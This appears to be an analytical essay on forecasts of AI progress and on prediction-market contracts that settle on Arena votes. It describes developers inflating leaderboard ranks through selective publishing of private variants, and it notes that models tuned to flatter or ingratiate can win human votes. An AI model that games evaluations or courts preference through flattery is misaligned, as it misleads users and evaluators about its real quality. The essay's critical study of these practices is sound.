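The respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks, but they predicted too little progress on two others and too much on SWE-Bench Verified. They also gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it. Their largest error was on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

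Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, an unusual view, so their accuracy doesn't show that forecasters in general had stopped underestimating AI. Like the respondents, the widely read scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

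In 2026, AI again progressed faster than some careful forecasts had predicted. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long aKind of software task would take a human if the model can complete it at a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

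Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, graded ten of her own January forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, so she expected it to do about five of the ten (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August it had done roughly four, counting a mathematics result that she considered met "in spirit" and a simple computer game that probably qualified. Cotra thinks milestones arrived 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of her forecasts, but organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule, and no AI had come close to planning a wedding.

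Forecasters underestimated progress on six of the nine settled capability questions in the two tables, were about right on two and overestimated it on one. If misses in each direction were equally likely and independent, at least six of seven misses would be underestimates about 6% of the time. They aren't independent, because the same people made the first four forecasts with the same assumptions, so this is moderate evidence of a bias. The bias may not apply to every measure of AI progress. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

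### The olympiad gold medal

Google and OpenAI each announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Forecasts made closer to the event were better than those made in 2022. In Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, 216 traders at one point put the chance at 52%.

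Small changes in wording produced very different questions. In March 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. The July announcements alone weren't enough to resolve that question, because neither model was available to the public. A Manifold market on whether a model published before the contest would win gold closed at 2%, according to a listing on Accrue. Traders could therefore be right to expect a gold medal, but not from a model that customers could use.

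The gold medals also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. If one of the five had been harder, both companies would have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable. Luck mattered less a year later, since several AI systems earned perfect scores.

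### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

Several groups had made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. On Metaculus, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025 in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. Manifold had two markets on the Riemann hypothesis, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem, and AIGazine reported their figure for 2030.

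| Event | Forecast | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | Before July 2025 | No |
| AI solves or helps solve one by 2030 | 20% | 2025 | Yes |
| Humans and AI together prove Riemann by 2028 | 8% | October 2025 | Proved, awaiting the journal publication that the rules require |
| The same | 20% | February 2026 | The same |
| OpenAI is first to prove Riemann before 2027 | 3% | March 2026 | No |

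The experts' 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, and their estimate for 2040 was only 60%. The few traders on Manifold also gave too low a probability, but they raised it as models improved. The sceptics had been right about 2025, however. Aidan McLau, an AI commentator, had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem that year. None did, so that forecast scores 0.36.

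A stricter question shows how little a forecast may respond to events. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a solution found without human help and published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 its forecasters gave a 39% chance that this would happen before 2030. The figure was 28% by July 2025 and 26.5% in June 2026, months before the Riemann proof. Only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the last, so one or two newcomers could move the median. The question also stays open until 2070, and forecasters who expect no score for decades have little reason to return to update their answers.

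The Riemann proof may be hard to classify. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), mathematicians announced a separate, human-only proof on the same day, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original as a special case. Manifold's first market resolves to whichever approach first produces a proof that is peer-reviewed, accepted and published in a prestigious journal. If the human proof holds up and a journal publishes it first, "Pure Human Effort", which traders had priced at 1.7% in February, could win.

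### Correcting for a known bias

If forecasters usually underestimate AI progress, developers' accurate claims will usually exceed the forecast, so exceeding it is not in itself a good reason to doubt a claim.

Suppose, as in the first section's example, that 30% of claims are overstated, and that 90% of overstated claims exceed the median forecast. If the forecasters have no bias, about half of accurate claims will also exceed it. A claim above the forecast then has a 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35) ≈ 44% probability of being overstated. If forecasters lag so far behind progress that 80% of accurate claims exceed their median, the probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) ≈ 33%, only slightly above the 30% an observer would assume without a forecast.

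An observer can judge a claim better by first correcting the forecast for past errors. For the four benchmarks in AI Digest's survey with percentage scores, the outcomes differed from the median forecasts by −7.1, +20, +12.6 and +0.7 points. On average, outcomes were 6.6 points above the forecasts, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the same people expect 60% on a new test, the corrected forecast is about 67%. A developer's announced score of 75% would then be about 8 points above the forecast, which is within one standard deviation.

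1. The raw gap between claim and forecast is 15 points.
2. Adding the average past error raises the expected score to 66.6% and shrinks the gap to 8.4 points.
3. Four past errors give only a rough estimate of the average, so the uncertainty about the next one is somewhat wider: 12.1 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 13.5 points.
4. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true score is 75% or more is about 27%. Without the correction it would have been about 13%.

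Neither figure would justify an accusation of exaggeration. An observer who skipped the correction would find the claim about twice as surprising as they should.

Probabilities need a different adjustment, because adding a fixed number of points could push them above 100%. The usual method multiplies the odds. Suppose that milestones to which forecasters gave a 20% chance have happened 40% of the time. The odds should have been 0.4/0.6 rather than 0.2/0.8, or 2.67 times as high. Multiplying the odds of new forecasts by 2.67 raises 10% to 23% and 50% to 73%. A more general version, Platt scaling, also corrects forecasts that are too close to 50% or too far from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that Platt scaling modestly improved one set of forecasts, from a Brier score of 0.0999 to 0.0934.

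A correction can also make a forecast worse. Adding 6.6 points to the survey's 88% for SWE-Bench Verified gives 94.6%, even further from the actual 80.9%. Forecasters who learn that they underestimated progress may adjust on their own, and adding the old error to their new forecasts would then correct for it twice. The bias is probably real for benchmark scores, but too few questions have been settled to know how large it is now.

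### What developers' leaders promised

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve predictions about that year. Nine overestimated progress, by differing margins, and only one underestimated it. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Taylor points out that people who publish striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect fast progress. The sample therefore shows that prominent predictions often overestimated progress, not that everyone at AI companies exaggerates.

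The best-documented case is a March 2025 prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all code in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code he meant or whether throwaway scripts counted.

In September, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the prediction, and the chatbot gave it an F. The Information's column put the share of AI-generated code at about 40%, or 20% to 25% for code in actual products. In October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted the prediction as being about Anthropic alone and estimated that AI had written about 50% of the code merged into the company's shared software. A broader measure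 that included single-use scripts might have been closer to 90%.

Later figures from the company are also inconsistent. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%". But *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report, put it at more than 80% of merged code as of May. The Decoder (2026) gave "over 90%" in its headline and 80% in its article.

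On the most natural reading, then, Amodei missed his deadline, and the official figure eight months later still didn't establish that Anthropic had reached 90%. But he was right about the direction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude's share of the company's code had been in the low single digits in February 2025. A forecast of 20% by the following spring would have been much further off. The blog Daring Fireball had saved Amodei's prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that his main fault was being too glib.

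Amodei didn't give a probability for his promise, so scoring it requires supplying one. Redwood Research suggests that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance of success within six. Since it didn't happen, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.65² ≈ 0.42. A sceptic who gave it a 20% chance would score 0.04. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster leads a rival by one bit after giving the actual outcome twice the probability the rival did. The sceptic gave failure an 80% chance and Amodei in effect gave it 35%, so the sceptic leads by log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits. That fits Redwood Research's estimate that it would have gained a little over one bit on Amodei. This comparison is a reconstruction, because Redwood Research had predicted that the promise would fail but had not published a probability.

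Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether he was right depends on how reliable the work has to be. METR usually quotes time horizons at a 50% success rate, and in February 2026 traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 98.8% chance that its figure would exceed 10 hours that year. But at an 80% success rate, METR's result in May was just over three hours, and LEAP's median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030.

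Companies can also underestimate AI progress. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples, and the Riemann proof followed in November. LEAP's experts made a similar mistake at about the same time, so in this case neither OpenAI nor the experts would have been a good check on the other.

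Many promises can't be graded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. "May" is compatible with any outcome, though Newport treats the claim as a failure in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is more useful because the company described the abilities it meant, including intellect to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly falsify this expectation by the middle of 2027.

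### Borrowed evidence and disputed answers

AI Digest's survey happened to be open when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, so *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) could compare answers from before and after the announcement. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 rose from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

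These forecasts were more accurate because forecasters believed the developer, but that also made them useless as an independent check on the developer. When Epoch AI ran the test on o3, the highest score was 18.7%, about 6 points below the announced 25%. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the version of o3 that OpenAI announced and the one it released. Still, a forecaster who started from 25% and added a year's expected progress would have included those extra 6 points in the forecast. Someone who wants to audit an announcement should therefore use the last forecast made before it.

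Forecasters may also rely on developers by consulting their models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters, although professionals were still ahead of AI programs in Metaculus' own tournament. If many people consult the same few models, their forecasts will share the errors of models built by the companies under scrutiny.

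Even careful organisations write questions that readers misunderstand. LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of them would say in 2030 that "rapid progress" best described what had happened. The average answer was 23%, which AIGazine reported as 23% odds of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance of it being the majority view. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

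On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually decides the answer. The creator of *Will there be entry-level AI coders* settled it as NO but admitted it felt "incredibly close", and a trader complained that three chatbots had all favoured YES. The creator of *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* chose YES but thought either answer was defensible. Using these two markets to grade a developer's claims about coding would mean relying on two people's judgment of borderline cases.

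The outcome of some forecasting questions depends on the developer's own assessment of its models. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Some respondents had expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks, so they were forecasting the company's candour as well as its models' abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so the organisers had to void the question about it.

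The olympiad results differed in how far outsiders had confirmed them. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI announced its gold right after the closing ceremony, based on grading it had arranged itself. Google waited until the following Monday and had its answers marked by the olympiad's own graders. Manifold's market required only that reliable publications report the result within a month, so press reports of an unchecked company announcement might have been enough.

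The Information reported that in late 2025, traders on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next year that it had developed artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person. Such a contract would pay out even if the announcement were false.

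## Betting contracts on which model is best

Contracts on which company has the best model settle on votes that members of the public cast on Arena, not on a developer's own announcement. Polymarket and Kalshi have offered these contracts every month since at least August 2025, and commentators cite the prices as a judgment of new releases. The contracts test claims about rank, but only rank in Arena's votes.

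### What a trader buys

On Polymarket a trader chooses a company. A Google contract pays out if any eligible Google model leads Arena's text table at a set hour. On Kalshi the trader chooses a single model, under standing terms called Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) sets out the rules for December:

| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
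| What wins | One named model | Any eligible model from the named company |
| Time of the check on 31 December | 10 a.m. Eastern | Noon Eastern |
| What decides first place | Arena's "Rank (UB)" | Arena's "Rank" column |
| First tiebreaker | Higher Arena score | Higher Arena score, including unrounded digits |
| Later tiebreakers | More votes, then earlier release | Alphabetical order of company names |

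A new leader that appears at 11 a.m. would win on Polymarket and lose on Kalshi. Kalshi's contracts also name a model rather than a company, so a trader can be right about the company and still have no winning contract to buy there. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three models that Kalshi had listed lost.

Traders set the price by trading with one another. Someone who thinks Google has an 80% chance should pay up to 80 cents for a Google contract, and someone who thinks it is 60% should sell at any price above 60 cents. If they trade at 70 cents, the buyer will either gain 30 cents or lose 70. The price rises when buyers use up the cheapest offers, and falls when sellers use up the highest bids.

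Sellers ask for a little more than buyers bid, so the quoted prices of rival outcomes can add up to more than a dollar. In Robinhood's *Top AI this week* (2026), a market due on 23 May, a contract on Claude cost 97 cents, contracts on ChatGPT and Gemini cost 3 cents each, and two others cost a cent each. The prices added up to $1.05, though only one contract could pay out, so the 97 cents slightly overstated Claude's chances.

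### How votes become a rank

Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams and can compare models that have never met. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first, leaving ties aside, is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

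A lead of 100 points means that voters would choose the leader 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. Scores at the top of the table are usually close. On 24 November 2026, DeFi Rate recorded Google models in the first three places: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Carbon's 16-point lead over Neon implies that voters would choose it about 52% of the time.

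Each score also has a margin of error, which Rank (UB) takes into account. A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models that score higher by more than the margins. If the top two models score 1471 and 1462, each give or take 6 points, their ranges overlap, so both rank first and the tie rule decides who gets paid. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* had a harsher rule: a tie in Rank (UB) would settle every contract as No, and a trader who had picked the model with the highest score would have lost the whole stake.

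The contracts also specify whether a setting called style control is on. Voters tend to prefer answers that are longer or have more headings, lists and bold text. Style control, which Arena applies by default, estimates how much these features affect votes and removes the effect. Polymarket's and Kalshi's monthly contracts use the table with style control off. Either choice is defensible. The uncorrected table records which answers people picked, and the corrected one comes closer to measuring the quality of the content, but neither measures whether the answers were right.

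### GPT-5 in August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Sam Altman compared earlier models to a high school student and then a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Just before the launch, traders in Polymarket's contract on the best model at the end of August had given OpenAI about a 75% chance and Google about 25%. Marcus reports in *GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's price then fell to 14% within an hour, which he took as one sign of how badly the launch had gone. Google's price rose to roughly 80%.

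Google had not released anything new. Under the contract's rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, the company with the highest Arena score at noon on 31 August would win, with style control off. Alphabetical order would break a tie, so OpenAI had to beat Google outright. In the ranking without style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1471 points and GPT-5 had 1462. This is a simpler explanation than the one some people guessed, that traders expected Google to launch Gemini 3 before the end of the month.

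GPT-5 was first on Arena's main table. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the version with high reasoning effort led in every category, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* also listed it first on the text leaderboard. Gemini led the uncorrected table, which used the same votes, but Arena estimated that this lead came from the length and formatting of its answers. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to flatter users less, which may have lost it votes on both tables.

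The rule had been public all along, so it can't by itself explain why the price fell. Traders who had read it and still paid 75 cents wrongly expected GPT-5 to win without the correction. Others may have assumed that the default table would decide. If so, part of the fall would reflect those traders discovering the rule, but the price history doesn't show how much.

The surprise in the scores was probably small. Suppose traders had expected GPT-5 to lead Gemini by 20 points on the uncorrected table, with a standard deviation of 30. That implies a 75% chance of winning, which matches the price. GPT-5 instead trailed by 9 points, 29 points below that expectation. A 9-point deficit implies that voters would choose GPT-5 in 48.7% of direct comparisons with Gemini, compared with 52.9% for a 20-point lead. This difference of about four percentage points led to a 61-point fall in the price because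 the contract pays out only on the leader. With ten more points, GPT-5 would have been ahead, and the price would probably have risen.

If the contract had used the main table, OpenAI's price would presumably have risen too. The style control setting therefore determined which way the price moved, although traders did expect more of GPT-5 than it delivered. By the next month they could bet on either table. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* describes a separate contract with style control on.

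Many users were disappointed for reasons that the contract did not measure. Within hours they had posted examples of GPT-5's elementary mistakes, and 3,000 people successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. But the contract's price had moved before most people could test GPT-5, so it can't have reflected their experience. Not everyone got the version on Arena either, because ChatGPT chose automatically between stronger and weaker versions. Willison (2025) quoted the researcher Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at high effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort.

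Independent tests supported a more modest version of OpenAI's claim. GPT-5 led several of them, mostly by a few percentage points, and came second to xAI's Grok 4 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5* (2025), argued that a clumsy launch and an ambitious name had made people underrate a good set of models, and worried that officials in Washington were concluding that AI progress had stalled. He also noted that the stock market had barely reacted. Because prices on Polymarket had collapsed, the two markets did not support a single verdict on GPT-5.

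Google won the August contract. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won on Kalshi in August, September and October, so GPT-5 did not overtake it at any of those checks. The traders' final judgment about the contract was correct, but it didn't settle whether GPT-5 was the better model.

### Anthropic's run in 2026

DeFi Rate lists the results of 15 monthly contracts on each platform:

| Month | Winning company on Polymarket | Winning model on Kalshi |
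|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March to June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking version |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | None of those listed |
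| October 2026 | Google | None of those listed |

Traders did not expect Anthropic's run. In December 2025 they gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March and 65% at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. The Brier scores for those forecasts were 0.55 and 0.42, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The forecasts were still reasonable at the time, because Google was in first place in December and, across the 15 months, the company in first place was still there three months later in eight of 12 cases (67%).

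Once Anthropic led Arena's leaderboard, prices implied that it was almost certain to win. A bet on Claude cost 99 cents in Robinhood's *Best AI this week* (2026), due on 28 March, and 97 cents in the same broker's contract for 20 June. Prices can easily get this high because the leaderboard is public and changes slowly. Someone who knew nothing about the models and always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right in 12 of 14 months. A price of 97 cents a few days before the leaderboard is checked therefore adds little to what is already on Arena's own page.

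Comparisons with other tests are patchy, but they give reason for caution about using the contracts to judge which model is best. OpenAI won none of the 15 month-end contracts, although GPT-5 led both Arena's main table and Artificial Analysis's index soon after its launch. Anthropic won the September 2026 contract even though GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 that month.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on Artificial Analysis's index at maximum effort and on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3. But on 24 November, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning the month and Anthropic 1.45%. The traders were betting on votes, which favoured Google, so their odds weren't a mistake. But a new model needs time to collect votes, so the odds don't show that voters had compared Fable with Google's models and rejected it.

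Anthropic's eight wins in a row are good evidence that people liked Claude's answers for most of the year. They are weaker evidence that Claude was the most capable model throughout, because a model can write answers people prefer and still be worse at long programming tasks or difficult mathematics.

### How a developer can raise its score

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records covering 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could look at all the scores and publish only the best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome and unusual access to the data.

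Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the variants are identical, because the highest score is probably too high by chance. If each score has a random error with standard deviation *s*, the highest of two will be too high by 0.56*s* on average, the highest of 10 by about 1.5*s*, and the highest of 27 by about 2*s*.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model that answers questions about images. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

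Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from such random differences. The margins in the experiment were about 21 points either way, which implies an *s* of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would then gain about 22 points by chance.

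For noise alone, Arena's estimate of the effect is more believable than the higher ones in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another as showing about 50 points from 20. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a spread of about 65 points between them, far more than voting noise produces. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread themselves, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That implies a spread (*s*) of about 5 points, so 27 variants would gain about 10 points. Even this smaller gain is more than the 9-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 when the August price collapsed.

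Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in, since votes cast after the selection don't share it. If the original 3,000 votes still count toward the score, 2,000 new votes reduce an 11-point bias only to 6.6 points (11 × 3,000/5,000), and reducing it to 1 point takes 30,000 new votes. A contract that settles soon after a launch could therefore pay out on a variant whose high score was partly luck.

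A developer that enters the variant voters really prefer keeps its advantage when new votes come in. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, but it can also help them find the most ingratiating one. The conversational version of Llama 4 that Meta entered reached second place, as reported in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and users who tried the public version could not see why Llama 4 ranked so high. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. If the customised version had ranked first on the day a contract settled, traders who bet on Meta would have had a strong claim to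 be paid, even though nobody could use that model.

Developers can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain didn't carry over well to other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI judge, so the result may not apply to its human voters. The experiment suggests that developers could benefit from training on Arena data, but it doesn't show how much any real developer gained.

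Outsiders could also manipulate the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could alter the rankings if Arena had no defences. An attacker would first work out which model had written each anonymous answer, then vote for the model they wanted to promote. Arena's defences include bot detection and a daily limit on votes from each internet address. Still, a trader with a large position has a financial motive to manipulate the rankings, which an ordinary fan of a model lacks.

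### What Arena changed

Critics wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal in its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025, the organisation's name at the time). Under the policy, every developer may test multiple variants. Arena sends the private scores only to the developer and then removes the model. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena marks the public score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive. Arena also promised to list retired models and, from July 2025, to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it.

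These changes make the leaderboard easier to audit but don't remove the main advantage, since a developer can still test 10 variants and publish one without any label. Kalshi's terms don't mention provisional scores, so a model could apparently win a contract while Arena was warning readers about its score.

The policy does address the Llama 4 problem more directly. Only publicly available models may appear on the leaderboard, and a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, narrows this to developers' own models that are generally available worldwide. A company should no longer be able to advertise a rank earned by a model it hasn't released.

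In July 2026 Arena added two features that affect how traders should read the contracts. One is a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. The monthly contracts don't use it, though it comes closer to what most people mean by a better model. The other, AutoEval, gives new models an automatic rating while human votes accumulate. Polymarket's December rules exclude any model marked AutoEval. Otherwise, an automatic estimate could have decided a bet on human votes, so traders have to follow Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* as closely as the models.

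### Claims that a contract can settle

A best-model contract tests only one of the five kinds of claim in a launch announcement, the rank against rivals, and only if the company means its rank in Arena's text votes. It can't settle whether a model is the "most intelligent" or knows as much as someone with a PhD. It also doesn't measure the size of the lead, and a company contract doesn't track changes within a company. When Neon joined Carbon and Argon near the top of the table in November, Google gained another possible winner, but the contract couldn't show whether Neon was as good as Google said.

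Contracts on release dates test companies' promises, and they also need careful definitions. For a contract on whether GPT-5 would come out by 15 August 2025, Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, reproduces rules that accept an open beta or a rolling waiting list but not private access. A few days before the launch, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported a 75% chance of a release by 10 August, amid speculation that insiders were buying. GPT-5 did come out by then, but a 75% price that same week on OpenAI having the best model favored the wrong outcome.

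Contracts on a model's first Arena score come closer to measuring the size of an advance. Polymarket offered contracts on whether the next Claude Mythos model would start with at least 1520, 1530 or 1540 points. Struct listed the first two at 100% Yes and the last at 100% No, which implies a first score in the 1530s. Before the score is known, the gaps between the prices show how likely traders think each range is. If the three contracts cost 90, 60 and 20 cents, traders see a 30% chance of a score in the 1520s, 40% in the 1530s and 20% at 1540 or higher. An observer can then measure a surprise in points instead of inferring it from a contract on which model ranks first.

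Some of these contracts have attracted less trading. Orrery's *The market moved* lists one on the first score of the next Gemini model, which stood at 93 cents after only $659 of trading. In November 2024, Kalshi (2024) filed terms for a contract on the gap between OpenAI's and Google's best models. The contract's official name describes this gap as a "difference in capability", but under its terms the August 2025 result would have been a difference of 9 points.

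Even when a claim is about rank, Arena's voters do the checking, and the contract's price is useful only as a forecast of their votes. Before GPT-5's launch, the odds favoured OpenAI by three to one, so a sceptic looking there for signs of overstatement would have been reassured.

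## Thin trading, biased prices and deliberate manipulation

A contract's price can be a poor forecast even when its rules are clear and its traders have read them. Many AI contracts have so little money in them that one person could move the price a long way. Prices on busier contracts can still be biased without anyone intending it, and a developer or a rival might also move a price on purpose.

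### How much money is behind a price

Struct counted 1,104 traders and about $1 million in trades in a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by 15 August 2025. It counted only 108 traders and $24,000 in another contract on GPT-5's release date, which ended on 5 August, two days before the launch. The average trade was about $138 in the larger contract and $29 in the smaller. These totals overstate how much people had at risk, because they count the same money each time it changes hands. The latest trades that Struct lists for the larger contract include about $25,000 of shares bought at 99.9 cents, when the answer was practically certain.

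AI contracts are also tiny compared with political ones. A 2026 contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June drew $1.82 million, and contracts on the first Arena score of the next Claude Mythos model drew between $74,800 and $184,000 each. Polymarket's market on the winner of the 2024 presidential election recorded about $3.7 billion, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026). *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) counted $260 million of purchases in technology contracts, a category broader than AI, between November 2022 and March 2026. That was 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket in the paper's sample, an average of about $60,000 across 4,308 contracts.

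A developer has far more at stake. Anthropic's offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. If a favourable headline raised that value by a hundredth of a percent, the gain would be $150 million, 150 times the total trading in the larger GPT-5 contract. That percentage is an assumption, but there is a real example of a price move bringing publicity cheaply. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes a trader who spent about $20,000 in October 2004 to drive down the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election. The Wall Street Journal was among the papers that covered the fall, and a full-page advertisement in it would have cost $200,000.

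### What it costs to move a price

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that will always trade at a price set by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson devised the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program keeps track of how many Yes shares (*Y*) and No shares (*N*) it has sold, and computes

*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which their purchase increases *C*. The price of a Yes share is *p* = e^(*Y*/*b*) / (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)), and the constant *b* determines how far a purchase of a given size moves it. Someone who buys only Yes shares leaves *N* unchanged, so the sum inside the logarithm grows in the same proportion as 1 − *p* shrinks. Moving the price from *p* to *p*′ therefore costs

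cost = *b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*′))

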